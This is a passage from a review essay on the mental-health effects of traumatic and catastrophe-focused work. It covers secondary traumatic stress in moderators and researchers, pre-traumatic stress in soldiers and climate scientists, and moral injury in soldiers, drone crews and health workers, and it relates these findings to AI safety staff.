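The scores themselves look milder than that. The STS part of the questionnaire has ten items, each answered from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and the average total was 19.1. The average answer was therefore slightly below 2, one step up from "never". If hospital staff scored lower still, they weren't reporting many symptoms either, so "worse than a hospital in a pandemic" is less frightening than it sounds. But the researchers' scores varied widely, and the highest was 42 out of 50.

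Some researchers also thought their work had harmed their mental health. Two thirds of all respondents had had a mental health condition at some time, diagnosed or not. Of those 165 people, 29 (11% of the whole sample) said their research had contributed to it, and another 21 weren't sure. A quarter of all respondents had used alcohol or drugs to cope with feelings about their work, and a fifth had taken sick leave for the same reason.

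STS scores were higher among people who had experienced a mental health condition, people with a disability or chronic illness, and people who used qualitative methods, such as interviews and close reading. Each group scored about six points higher than the researchers it was compared with, on a scale with a standard deviation of ten. Bennett and colleagues tested each factor separately, so they can't tell how much the groups overlap. The result for mental health conditions is also hard to interpret, because someone with anxiety is likely to score higher on a questionnaire about intrusive, frightening thoughts whatever their job.

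The result for qualitative methods is more informative, though only 35 people in the sample used no qualitative methods. The result fits the idea that detailed stories about individuals do more harm than statistics. By analogy, a red-teamer who reads whole conversations might be at greater risk than a colleague who sees only a table of failure rates, but nobody has tested this.

Some of the expected risk factors made no clear difference. Junior researchers had no more STS than senior ones, and people on temporary contracts had no more than permanent staff. People trained in reflective practice or in managing their own well-being didn't have lower STS, but they did get more satisfaction from their work.

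Bennett and colleagues also asked what support people had and what they wanted. Only 4% had ever had a well-being plan, while 41% wanted one. About 6% had limits on the time they spent on traumatic cases, and 23% wanted them. Of the researchers who had written a grant application, 87% had never included the cost of staff support, most often because it hadn't occurred to them.

Interviews give a better idea of what the distress is like. Bennett and colleagues describe a study of eight research assistants who processed case notes for a suicide-prevention trial in New Zealand. The assistants never met the patients, but they read detailed histories of self-harm and abuse. They described getting drawn into individual stories and dwelling on them, and an exhaustion that built up over a long study. They had no clinical training and felt unprepared. In another study, ten researchers on a project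 about gender-based violence described a continuing worry about particular participants and frustration at not being able to make things better for them. Samples like these can't provide a rate of harm, but they show that reading case notes at a desk can be enough to distress people.

### Workers who stay well

Most people in most of these studies were not in serious distress. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 57% of moderators scored in the non-clinical range, as did more than a third of those who saw distressing material every day.

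Of the 160 moderators, 89 had previously worked in customer support at the company, and half of these said their well-being had improved since the move. Spence and DeMarco hadn't expected this, and suggest that the company's well-being service, which was designed around the demands of moderating, may have helped. These moderators may also have felt better because their previous job, answering complaints from players of online games, was unpleasant. Neither survey of moderators found a significant link between exposure and general well-being, as opposed to distress and secondary trauma. In a trial with the Ugandan interviewers, distress did not rise.

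Many people also find the work rewarding. The UK researchers averaged 38.1 out of 50 for compassion satisfaction. Their typical answer to questions about fulfilment was close to 4 out of 5, twice their typical answer about trauma symptoms. Some people also feel they have grown through the work, but Joy and Thomas linked such growth to vicarious trauma, so a worker who reports it may well have been harmed too.

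Researchers could easily have missed more good news of this kind. The scoping review of police who investigate online child abuse found that studies measured satisfaction less often than stress. However, workers who find meaning in a task may put up with symptoms for longer than they should.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists the main figures. The eight figures in the right-hand column do not all measure the same thing, as the column before it shows.

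| Group | Who took part | What counted as harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators, open survey | 188 people who answered online | Moderate-to-severe distress in the past week | 34.6% |
| Moderators, one company | 160 of about 200 staff | Moderate-to-severe distress in the past week | 24.4% |
| Moderators at contractors and in the US | Two samples of volunteers | Score above a cut-off for probable PTSD | About 26% |
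| Former Facebook moderators in Kenya | 144 of 185 people in a lawsuit | A doctor's finding of severe PTSD | 81% |
| US child abuse investigators | Members of a national task force | High level of STS | 25% |
| Human rights workers | 346 online volunteers, current and former | PTSD criteria on a questionnaire | 19.4% |
| Canadian lawyers | Practising lawyers | PTSD over eight months | 13% |
| UK mental health researchers | 254 online volunteers | Belief that work contributed to a mental health condition | 11% |

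The rate depends on which cutoff researchers use, even with the same people and the same questionnaire. In the first survey of moderators, 34.6% had moderate-to-severe distress, 47.6% reached a score associated with clinical depression, and 53.0% scored above the cutoff that separates patients from everyone else.

Voluntary participation can distort the figures much more. Suppose that 15% of 1,000 moderators are in serious distress, and that 30% of them fill in a survey, compared with 10% of the others. The survey will receive 45 answers from distressed moderators and 85 from the rest, giving a distress rate of 35%. Surveys can also understate distress if staff fear that their employer will see their answers. In the replication, moderators who worried about the confidentiality of the company's well-being service had markedly higher distress, so the most distressed people may also be the least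 willing to disclose it.

Very few studies have a response rate, and without one a reader can't tell which way the bias runs. Çınaroğlu and Yılmazer found no response rate against a defined group in any of the 13 quantitative studies they reviewed. *The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 500 American investigators and examiners anonymously online. That is a large sample for this field, which makes the estimates more precise but doesn't make the people who answered any more typical.

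Almost no studies measure workers before they start, so researchers can't separate the harm the job caused from the distress people brought with them. Moderators are often young and may live far from home or work at night, any of which could raise their distress scores. In their American sample, Gauthier and colleagues compared moderators with data labellers, which helps, but the two groups may have differed before they took their jobs.

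Surveys of current moderators probably miss some of the worst cases because those people have left. This may be why longer-serving moderators at one company reported less STS. For example, 30 of 100 new moderators might become ill. If 20 of those 30 leave, along with 10 of the 70 who stayed well, a survey of the remaining 70 will find only 10 ill people, or 14%. The Kenyan sample has the opposite problem because it consists entirely of former moderators who are suing over the job, and the lawsuit brought severe cases together. These differences in sampling must explain some of the gap between 26% and 81%.

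### A plausible range and the risk factors that recur

A fair reading of the evidence is that between one in ten and one in four people who see or read traumatic material on most working days have probable PTSD or a comparable level of STS at a given time. This range is a judgement, not a statistical estimate. The lower end is slightly below the figure for Canadian lawyers because that figure is cumulative, and the upper end is close to the results for moderators and American investigators. The range excludes the Kenyan figure because it comes from a lawsuit, which can't establish a rate. A workplace with pay, time pressure and secrecy similar to those in the Kenyan case could still have a rate much higher than one in four.

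The work itself has probably harmed a smaller share of people than the questionnaires identify, because they pick up some people who wouldn't receive a diagnosis and some who would have been ill in any job. Gauthier and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 4% of people exposed to a potentially traumatic event develop PTSD. Daily exposure could plausibly multiply that risk, but a result six times as high is a reason to look carefully at the sample. General distress is more common than PTSD, affecting between a quarter and a third of moderators, but much of it might have been there anyway, judging by the figure for students.

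How far this range applies to AI safety staff depends on what they do. A red-teamer who spends every day on abusive conversations has exposure similar to that of the people studied, at least in frequency. None of these studies offers a usable rate for an s-risk researcher who reads no accounts of real atrocities.

The studies agree more about who is at risk than about how many people are harmed. Several link risk to frequency of exposure. In the replication, daily viewers fared worse than everyone else. Frequency also mattered in the review of lawyers, and research on journalists who view violent footage suggests the same. *Impact of Traumatic Material on Professionals in Analytical and Secondary Investigative Roles* reports that some earlier studies of criminal justice staff found no link between a heavy workload and STS, but did find one between STS and time spent on disturbing material.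 A manager who looks only at total hours could therefore miss the person most at risk.

Support at work comes up nearly as often in these studies. Moderators with supportive colleagues reported less distress in the first survey, and Gauthier and colleagues found more depression among those who thought their workplace cared little about wellness. They argue that how the work is organised and how people respond to it matter, as well as the amount of exposure. Almost all the evidence is cross-sectional, though, and depression can make any workplace seem uncaring.

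Habits of thought also matter, much as Ehlers and Clark would expect. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, negative thoughts about oneself and avoidant coping, such as denial or drinking, were associated with worse PTSD and depression, and they still predicted symptoms three months later. Among human rights workers, perfectionism and harsh self-judgement about work were associated with more severe PTSD. People who believe that a mistake in their research could lead to deaths may recognise both traits in themselves.

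The remaining factor is personal history. Lawyers with past trauma had more secondary trauma, and the UK researchers who had experienced a mental health condition had more STS. Çınaroğlu and Yılmazer give the clearest evidence that personal loss adds to the strain of helping others. Responders who lived in the earthquake zone or had been affected by the disaster scored about ten points higher on the Secondary Traumatic Stress Scale than those from elsewhere, although the true difference could be from 2 to 19 points. In the largest study they reviewed, STS was higher among responders who had been bereaved, higher again among those whose homes had been destroyed, and highest among those who had been injured. Those losses came from the same disaster the responders were working on, so a desk worker's personal history may matter most when the material resembles it. For example, a red-teamer who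 was abused as a child could be at particular risk from playing an abuser, even if she copes well with every other kind of test.

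## Does working on a catastrophe that has not happened cause similar harm?

The moderators, investigators and researchers in those studies mostly worked with records or accounts of real events. S-risk researchers have no such records, and neither do threat modellers while working on an attack they have invented. In Ehlers and Clark's model, symptoms persist because of a sense of current threat. The model starts from the memory of a trauma, so it seems not to cover either group, but a person who expects a catastrophe may have that sense of threat without such a memory.

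People certainly can have intrusive, frightening images of things that haven't happened. It is much less clear how often such images make anybody ill.

### Soldiers before deployment

The psychologists Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin wrote a questionnaire about PTSD symptoms that concern possible future events instead of past ones. It asks about involuntary images of those events and the avoidance and arousal that go with them, which Berntsen and Rubin call pre-traumatic stress reactions. In *Pretraumatic Stress Reactions in Soldiers Deployed to Afghanistan* (2015), they gave the questionnaire to Danish soldiers who served in Helmand province in 2009. Aarhus University's *New methods in the fight against post-traumatic stress disorder* reports 218 soldiers, while *Predictors of pretraumatic stress during the COVID-19 pandemic in Poland* (Łyś, Huflejt-Łukasik and colleagues, 2023) reports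 610.

The soldiers answered questions five to six weeks before they left, again in Afghanistan, and then three weeks and three months after they came home. Their six-month tour was violent. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Healing the Wounds of the Future*, about half were combat soldiers, and seven in ten reported killing an enemy.

Images of the future troubled the soldiers about as much as memories of real events did. Soldiers who scored higher before leaving also had more PTSD symptoms during and after the tour. The PTSD symptoms they already had and the combat they later saw don't fully explain this link, because it remained after Berntsen and Rubin adjusted for both.

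The study can't show that imagining battle injured the soldiers. Łyś and colleagues note that pre-traumatic stress was also correlated with neuroticism and depression, so some soldiers may have been prone to distress about both the past and the future. Scores on the new questionnaire were also highly correlated with scores on a standard PTSD measure, as one would expect if both partly measure a general tendency to distress. These soldiers also did go to war, whereas the best comparison for threat modelling would be soldiers who prepared for a deployment that never took place.

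Few of them became ill in any case, and Aarhus University describes their mental health as generally good. *Embattled Childhoods May Be the Real Trauma for Soldiers With PTSD*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports another study by Berntsen and colleagues, in which 84% of soldiers had no PTSD symptoms or recovered quickly from mild ones. About 13% had significant symptoms before they left, which eased in Afghanistan. They may have found waiting to go harder than being at war, or they may have been glad to get away from home.

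### Fear of infection in the pandemic

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers were able to study feared events in civilians. For *Why the COVID-19 pandemic is a traumatic stressor* (2021), Bridgland, Moeck and colleagues surveyed 1,040 adults in five English-speaking countries in April 2020, recruiting them through two paid-survey websites. Participants rated 20 PTSD symptoms in relation to the pandemic and marked whether each concerned a past, present or future event. Among them, 73.5% reported at least one symptom about an event that hadn't happened, and half reported intrusive symptoms of this kind. About 13% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD.

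The 73.5% is less striking than it looks, because a participant needed only one symptom, at any level above "not at all", to be counted. Only 1.7% attributed their symptoms to the future alone, while nearly half attributed them to past, present and future together. The pandemic was also already killing people, and most participants were living with its restrictions.

Bridgland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured ordinary worry. They think worry is unlikely to fully explain their results, because they asked people to name the particular events they feared. But many PTSD symptoms aren't about any event. Łyś and colleagues adapted Berntsen and Rubin's questionnaire for Covid-19, and 11 of the 20 items in their version, such as losing interest in activities one used to enjoy, don't mention the feared infection. A depressed person could score highly on those items without being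 afraid of the virus.

### Climate scientists

Climate scientists resemble threat modellers more closely than soldiers do, because they spend years forecasting serious harm and tend to believe their forecasts. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford cites a 2024 *Guardian* survey of 380 senior authors and editors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Only 6% thought the world could still limit warming to 1.5 °C.

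The best-known figure for climate scientists' distress comes from the journal *Nature*, which emailed 233 IPCC authors and review editors in September 2021 and received 92 replies. Of those who replied, 61% said climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress, and 21% said they felt this often, according to *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024). The rate among all 233 could be anywhere from 24%, if none of those who didn't reply were distressed, to 85%, if all of them were.

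YouGov asked American adults the same question, and 35% reported such distress. The gap might be due to the scientists' work or to their beliefs, since many Americans don't think climate change is much of a threat. A fairer comparison would be with people who are equally convinced of the danger but work in other fields. Distress about the climate is also common outside science. In *Climate change distress and impairment in Germany*, more than 62% of participants said that thinking about climate change made them worry about the future.

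None of these figures shows whether the distress interferes with anybody's life. Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, asked about both. They emailed invitations to research centres, universities, and public and private bodies in Chile, and 249 people who research climate change completed the relevant questions. Nearly half (47%) said they felt distress about climate change frequently or every day. Far fewer reported that it often disrupted their lives:

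| Effect of thinking or worrying about climate change | Never or almost never | Sometimes | Almost always or always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to cry | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Difficulty concentrating | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Interference with work or study | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Difficulty sleeping | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Nightmares | 85% | 13% | 2% |

Taken alone, the 47% overstates the problem among Chilean climate scientists and the 2% understates it. Sapiains and colleagues conclude that most of these scientists are affected emotionally but that the practical consequences are still fairly mild. However, the 31% who said it interfered with their work at least sometimes shouldn't be ignored. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a survey of people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 45% said that worry about the climate harmed their daily functioning. The questions differed, but there is no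 obvious sign here that studying the climate for a living does more harm than reading about it does to young people.

In Chile, researchers with more than ten years in the field reported less climate anxiety than those with under two, averaging 1.70 against 1.98 on a scale from 1 to 5. We would expect the opposite if the harm from bad forecasts accumulated over a career. But the experienced researchers may have learned to cope, or the most anxious may have left, as may also have happened among content moderators. The experienced group was probably also older, and older researchers in the sample were less anxious. Chile has also had a long drought, huge fires and floods, so these researchers were not dealing only with future harm.

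There is little other research. The 2024 scoping review included 18 publications, many of them commentaries or personal reflections. Three analysed the same collection of letters by scientists who had been invited to say how they felt about climate change. One of the three examined 43 of the letters and found frustration in 13, hopefulness in 11, concern in 11 and sadness in 9. Seven publications discussed scientists' emotional responses, but none of these specifically discussed mental health problems.

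So people seem to be distressed by expected atrocities as well as recorded ones. The evidence that anticipating a catastrophe as part of one's job causes a disorder is much weaker.

### Ecologists

Some ecologists have already seen a catastrophe damage the habitats they study. *Front line scientists call for mental health support* (Conroy, 2020) describes Daniella Teixeira's return to Kangaroo Island, Australia, after bushfires had burned a third of it. Teixeira had studied the island's glossy black cockatoos for her doctorate, and she found their nest boxes melted. She felt numb and deeply sad, and didn't know where to look for help.

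A year earlier, three researchers had written to the journal *Science* that many scientists have "strong grief responses" to the destruction of nature. They called it "dangerously misguided" to assume that scientists are dispassionate observers, according to the University of Exeter's *Scientists 'must be allowed to cry' about destruction of nature*. David Barnes, a marine ecologist with the British Antarctic Survey, did not welcome the letter. He told Nexus Media News that the damage hurts, but that independence is crucial for scientists.

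These accounts don't show how common the harm is, because the people who spoke to reporters or wrote letters were those with something to say about grief. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* describes research on such grief as scarce and mostly qualitative. Ecologists are also an imperfect analogy for threat modellers, since Teixeira was mourning a place she knew and had already lost.

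Conroy's article suggests that the subject matter may not be the worst part of such jobs. In 2019 the psychologist Maggie Turp ran a support group for a term at a climate research institute in London. Climate scientists there said that hostile public reactions and the pressure to stay objective drained them most. Researchers who warn of other catastrophes could face the same hostility and pressure.

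### Nuclear war and psychic numbing

People who planned for nuclear war had to think about deaths on a scale that nobody had seen. The best-known idea about what this does to a person is psychic numbing, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton defined as essentially a diminished capacity to feel (Columbia University, *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*). He developed the idea from interviews with Hiroshima survivors, and later extended it to the people who made and relied on nuclear weapons, and to American society as a whole. His work was foundational to the understanding of trauma (Lifton, Crawford and Evangelista, introduction to *War Begets War*, 2025).

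He didn't think all numbing was bad. In Being Fully Human's *InnerViews* (2021), he discusses a selective, professional kind that a surgeon needs during a delicate operation. He adds that professionals must also keep their moral sense and stay open to some of the pain. On this view, a planner estimating forty million deaths needs some numbing to finish the estimate. But the planner could stop noticing what the number means, and then recommend something he would otherwise have found monstrous.

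This is a plausible account of a real hazard, but the evidence for it is quite unlike Berntsen and Rubin's. Lifton interviewed survivors of an actual bombing, and he extended his account to planners and the public through his reading of history. Lifton (1987) wrote that he was concerned with "collective mental pictures" and defended psychohistory, the study of how history shapes individual minds, while admitting that it was "much-maligned". He interpreted the life of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the first atomic bombs, in the same way. He thought it Oppenheimer's tragedy that his gifts found their fullest use in a weapon that could destroy humanity. That is a judgement about one life, and we can't use it to estimate what share of weapons planners came to harm.

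Numbing is also hard to test, because a planner's distress can be taken as evidence that the work has hurt him, and his calm as evidence that he is numb. A researcher would need independent evidence of numbing, such as the planner becoming cold towards his family or overlooking moral objections he used to raise.

The same difficulty arises with climate scientists. One quoted in the 2024 scoping review was sometimes amazed that she could know so much and yet set so much of it aside. Lifton might have called this numbing. The review says such distancing may protect people by letting them keep working without being overwhelmed, but warns that constantly holding emotions down may wear them out. Ehlers and Clark would want to know whether the scientist could think about the subject when she chose to. If she couldn't, she would be avoiding it rather than taking a rest from it.

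### How a possible catastrophe differs from a recorded one

Most work on future catastrophes involves no recordings. A table of probabilities leaves none of the sensory memories that Ehlers and Clark describe, so an s-risk researcher's mental images come from her own imagination. This ought to protect people who don't picture things vividly, but others may be more vulnerable. The review *Mental Time Travel in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* describes "flashforwards", detailed, emotional images of the future that feel as if they are happening now. Survivors of the Chernobyl disaster had them about illnesses they might develop. But these survivors had already been exposed to radiation, so their fears had a basis in their own past. It is unknown whether a researcher would have equally powerful images of a wholly hypothetical disaster, where she has no such exposure.

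A feared catastrophe may also have no end date. Łyś and colleagues cite a study of 102 pregnant people in which 8.8% had symptoms of traumatic stress about the coming delivery, but a pregnancy ends within months, and a soldier's tour ends too. In Ehlers and Clark's model, the driver who avoids the dark can recover by driving at night and getting home safely. No single experience can do that for a threat modeller, because a year without an attack does not rule out one the next year.

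The personal stakes are also usually higher, because an analyst's own children could be among the victims of a future catastrophe, whereas the victims in a case file are strangers. When Bridgland and colleagues asked people which future event troubled them most, 38% chose the death of family or close friends and 22% their own illness or death. Beliefs about the future can also affect major life decisions without causing any symptoms. In *Nature*'s survey, 17% of the IPCC scientists said that climate change had affected their decisions about having children. The figure for American adults was 18%, so this doesn't seem specific to scientists either.

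Uncertainty could make things better or worse. It leaves room for hope, but more than 43% of participants in the German study said that not knowing how climate change would progress scared them. It also means that a threat modeller might help to prevent the massacre he is imagining, which nobody can do for one that has already happened. There is a little evidence that being useful helps. In the main study by Łyś and colleagues, which began with 1,067 people, those who did more to help others in the first wave had less pre-traumatic stress in the second. In their small pilot study, though, more helpful people were more stressed.

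### When is fear of a real danger an illness?

A soldier who pictured an ambush on his way to Helmand wasn't being irrational. Many psychologists say the same about people who fear climate change, and object to treating them as patients. The 2024 scoping review argues that cognitive behavioural therapy often helps people see that what they fear is unlikely or less terrible than they think, but a climate scientist's fears may be accurate, so there may be no error for a therapist to correct. *Climate worry* calls such worry an adequate reaction to a real threat. *Climate change and mental health*, a position paper of the European Psychiatric Association, warns against pathologising emotional responses that can lead people to act constructively.

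Bridgland and colleagues think the pandemic counts as a traumatic stressor, but they too worry that stretching the idea of trauma to cover normal stress will make it harder to learn what causes PTSD. A diagnosis could also undermine a researcher whose job is to judge risks, because colleagues could start to treat her high estimate of danger as a symptom. She might then hide her distress to protect her credibility.

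Others point out that an accurate fear can still do damage. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* says that climate anxiety can be clinically significant when people can't control it, though it isn't a mental disorder. It cites a New Zealand study in which people who were more concerned about climate change became somewhat more distressed over the following year. *Climate change anxiety*, an editorial, reports that people with more climate anxiety did worse on tests of sustained attention, even after researchers controlled for general anxiety and depression. That result is a correlation, so poor attention might have come first.

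The evidence that treatment helps is weaker than the evidence that some people are impaired. Berntsen and Rubin suggest mindfulness and adding frequently imagined future traumas to exposure therapy, in which patients repeatedly face what they fear. Exposure therapy has a good record with memories of past trauma, so it is reasonable to hope that it would work for images of the future, but that is an extrapolation, not a trial result. Trauma patients learn, in part, that the danger is over, and a therapist can't promise that to someone who studies a danger still to come.

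Much of this dispute goes away if one asks separately whether a fear is accurate and whether it is disabling. People with cancer are right to be afraid, and some of them also have depression that a doctor can treat. Keeping the two questions separate matters even more when experts disagree about the catastrophe. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are changing the climate, so one can say at least roughly how much fear is proportionate, but there is no such consensus about s-risks.

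Suppose two s-risk researchers give the same probability to the same terrible future. One thinks about it at work, is sometimes sad about it, and goes home to cook dinner. The other has slept four hours a night for two months and can't read to her daughter without picturing what might happen to the child. Only the second needs treatment, and her doctor can start with her sleep without judging the probability.

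## When does work cause moral injury?

The s-risk researcher who couldn't sleep was afraid of what might happen. A worker can also be troubled by what she has done, or by what her employer has done with her help. Most research on moral injury concerns soldiers, but some covers drone crews and health workers, whose jobs are in some ways closer to AI safety work.

### From an event to an injury

Litz and colleagues describe moral injury as the end of a causal chain. For example, a soldier at a checkpoint might fire at a car that doesn't slow down, then learn that the driver was a civilian who had misunderstood the signal.

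Litz and colleagues would call the shooting a "potentially" morally injurious event, because the same event harms some soldiers and not others. It harms a soldier only if he realises that it conflicts with his moral beliefs, which may happen much later. While he is among other soldiers, his training and their acceptance help him make sense of what he did, but he may find that much harder at home with his family.

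A lot then depends on how he explains the shooting to himself. He might think, "It was dark and I had two seconds to decide." This attributes the shooting to the circumstances of one night and leaves his view of himself mostly intact. If he thinks, "I'm a murderer, and I always was," he attributes it to a permanent flaw in his character. Litz and colleagues expect the first explanation to lead towards recovery and the second towards lasting shame. They distinguish shame, which concerns the whole self and makes people want to hide, from guilt, which concerns a particular act and often moves people to make amends.

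Hiding makes the injury worse. If the soldier avoids his friends and tells nobody, he never meets someone who knows what happened and still thinks well of him. The longer this lasts, the surer he becomes that he can't be forgiven. He may drink, take reckless risks or back away from anything good that happens to him. The memory keeps returning, and each time he feels more ashamed and has more reason to withdraw. Ehlers and Clark's driver, who never drives after dark, is stuck in a similar way, though she is avoiding danger rather than judgement.

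Some evidence supports the middle of this chain. Litz and colleagues describe a study by Henning and Frueh in which guilt about combat accounted for 30% of the variation in veterans' intrusion and avoidance symptoms, but only 8% of the variation in overall PTSD severity. Once Henning and Frueh took guilt into account, the amount of combat no longer predicted symptoms. In another study, of 1,248 Vietnam veterans, guilt explained part of the link between atrocities and both PTSD and depression. But these veterans were looking back on the war years later, and depression may have made them judge their past more harshly. The evidence for the later steps, withdrawal and self-punishment, comes mainly from research on shame in general.

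Woodhams and Duran suspect that belief in a just world puts new police analysts at risk, but Litz and colleagues' model predicts that it may protect people against moral injury. Someone who believes in justice may also believe that a wrongdoer can make up for what he did. Their evidence comes largely from prisoners, so it may not apply to soldiers or analysts.

### Acting, failing to act and being betrayed

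The soldier at the checkpoint acted. His friend might have seen that the driver was confused but said nothing, and both might have been following an order their commander knew was reckless.

In the studies that Litz and colleagues reviewed, taking part in atrocities seemed to do more harm than witnessing them. There is less evidence about failing to act. One group of researchers found that killing and failing to prevent killing were both more strongly related to PTSD and suicide than passive roles were. However, Litz and colleagues knew of no study that had examined failing to prevent an atrocity on its own.

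*Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury*, a study of soldiers, treats Litz's and Shay's definitions of moral injury as complementary. Litz's emphasises self-blame, while Shay's emphasises betrayal and blame of trusted others, or even of "the system". Soldiers often feel both kinds of blame. *Mechanisms of Moral Injury Following Military Sexual Trauma and Combat* adds rage to guilt and shame as emotions that lead to moral injury.

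The accounts differ on blame. According to Litz and colleagues, a soldier who blames something outside himself is on the way to recovery. But on Shay's account, if he blames a commander he trusted, the blame is part of the injury. Although blaming the darkness and blaming a commander are both external explanations, they probably have quite different effects.

*Moral injury research at a crossroads*, a 2026 critique, describes how the field moved after 2009 from Shay's concern with relationships towards conflict within the individual. An employer can pay for therapy if the injury is a conflict within the worker, but may have something to put right if the injury is a betrayal.

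### Soldiers who killed

The largest body of evidence compares veterans who killed with veterans who didn't. In a government study of Vietnam veterans, 47% said they had killed someone in combat or believed they had. The psychologist Shira Maguen analysed the data at UCSF and found that these veterans had more PTSD symptoms, violent behaviour, dissociation (feeling cut off from one's own thoughts or feelings) and trouble with work and relationships (UCSF, 2009). She stressed that the study couldn't show why.

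Litz and colleagues report that in MacNair's research (*Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress*, 2002), veterans who had killed in light combat had more PTSD symptoms than those who had been through heavy combat without killing. This is some evidence against the explanation that soldiers who kill have more symptoms because they have usually seen more fighting.

In *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms*, Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues (2010) tried to separate the effects of killing from those of combat in a more recent war. They used the health screening that 2,797 American soldiers completed after returning from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed others in combat, or had reason to believe that others had died as a result of their actions. The analysis controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, education, relationship status and combat exposure, which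 meant whether the soldier had been wounded, seen dead bodies or witnessed a killing.

The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how strongly each factor predicts an outcome when the others stay the same. Zero means no relationship.

| Outcome | Killing | Combat exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Depression symptoms | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.07 | 0.10 |
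| Anger | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Soldiers who had killed also had 47% higher odds of relationship problems, which combat exposure did not predict.

Killing weakly predicted several kinds of trouble, and it was a much weaker predictor of PTSD than combat was. Even the small coefficient may be too high. Three yes-or-no questions can't distinguish a soldier who had one bad day from one who fought every week, so the coefficient for killing may partly reflect that difference. Maguen and colleagues also had no information about the soldiers' mental health before deployment. The lack of any link with depression is a little surprising, since a person full of shame would often be depressed too.

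Nobody asked these soldiers whether they thought the killing was wrong, either. Maguen and colleagues mention a study of Vietnam veterans in which atrocities stopped predicting PTSD once the researchers removed killing from the measure. Killing might therefore harm people whether or not it violates their morals. If so, these studies are weaker evidence for moral injury than they first appear.

### Drone crews

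A drone operator may watch someone for days, take part in a strike, see the aftermath on a screen and then drive home. Operators are usually in no physical danger, so any trauma symptoms are unlikely to come from fear for their own lives.

PTSD doesn't seem to be especially common among drone operators. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, examined the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 who had operated drones. Doctors had diagnosed PTSD in 3.3% of the operators and 6.9% of the others. The operators were younger and had seen less combat, but their rate of new diagnoses was still 34% lower after the researchers adjusted for these differences and for sex, race, marital status, religion, aptitude scores, length of service and PTSD screening.

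This study is very large and uses real diagnoses, which is rare in this field. But operators were also 35% less likely to have been screened for PTSD, and among soldiers who were screened, operators' adjusted scores were no different from anyone else's, so some cases may have gone unnoticed. Many Army operators do surveillance and never fire a weapon, and the records don't measure guilt or shame.

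*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) reports a survey of 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. About 6% met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders, or had more often felt partly responsible for bystanders' injuries or deaths. They were also higher for those who worked 51 hours a week or more.

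*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) studied moral injury itself in about 370 drone personnel. Events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility were most strongly linked to it. Exposure to combat events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders, but support from leaders was tied most closely to feelings of betrayal, as Shay might have predicted. The analysis considered each kind of event only alongside support, so it didn't rule out other explanations such as long hours or earlier trauma.

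Colon Rivera and colleagues used the Moral Injury Events Scale, which was designed to measure exposure to moral transgressions and betrayals. Someone who has watched a strike hurt bystanders will naturally report having witnessed something wrong. The two answers are therefore linked partly because the questions overlap, and the link doesn't show that the person has suffered lasting harm.

Smaller studies suggest distress that falls short of PTSD. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators* (Phillips, Sherwood and colleagues, 2019) found that none of the British operators it studied had probable PTSD, but 30% had milder symptoms of it and 70% said that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The stressors they mentioned most were the timing of the work and their shifts. In an American study reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74%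 of the pilots interviewed had an emotional reaction to their first strike, which seems a healthy response to killing someone.

### Health workers

During the Covid-19 pandemic, some hospital staff had to decide who would get scarce care, or carry out decisions they thought were wrong. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* lists events that could cause moral injury, including taking life-saving resources from one patient to try to save another and watching managers ration resources badly. It also cites a study in which American health workers' moral injury symptoms stayed stable over the first months of the pandemic, at levels similar to those of veterans just back from deployment.

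*Psychosocial impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on 4378 UK healthcare workers* found higher odds of PTSD, depression and alcohol misuse in staff who were highly exposed to morally injurious events. The data come from a single point in the first wave, when staff were also short of sleep and afraid of infection. A nurse who was already depressed might also have been more likely to see a decision as a moral failure.

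A smaller Israeli study separates betrayal from other events. The review *The Association of Moral Injury and Healthcare Clinicians' Wellbeing* describes the study, in which Zerach and Levi-Belz surveyed 296 health and social care workers and grouped them by the events they reported. Workers who reported mainly betrayal had more symptoms of PTSD and moral injury than those with little exposure, and were more self-critical. The same was true of workers with high exposure to all kinds of event, who also had more depression. The self-criticism suggests that people who feel betrayed may still blame themselves.

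These studies measured morally injurious events in general, so they can't show the effect of rationing alone. Conditions at work may matter as much as any single decision. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers*, a national study of staff at US veterans' hospitals, connects moral injury with organisational culture and with working conditions that managers could change.

### Is moral injury a separate condition?

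The argument for distinguishing moral injury from PTSD is that theories of PTSD are mostly about fear, and the soldier at the checkpoint isn't afraid. Treating him for fear could miss what is wrong. According to *Cross-disciplinary insights on moral injury conceptualization and care*, Shay introduced the concept because his patients had symptoms that didn't fit the PTSD criteria.

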